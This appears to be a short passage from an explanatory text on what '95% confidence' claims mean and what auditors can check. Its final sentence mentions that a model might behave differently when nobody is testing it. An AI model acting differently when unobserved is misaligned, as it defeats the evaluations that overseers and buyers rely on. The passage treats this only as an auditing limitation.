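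This advantage depends on someone checking the assumptions. A buyer may read "95% confidence" as a promise about the product's future, but it describes how reliable a procedure was under the conditions of the test. An auditor can use the company's records to check how many attempts it made, but it is much harder to check that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
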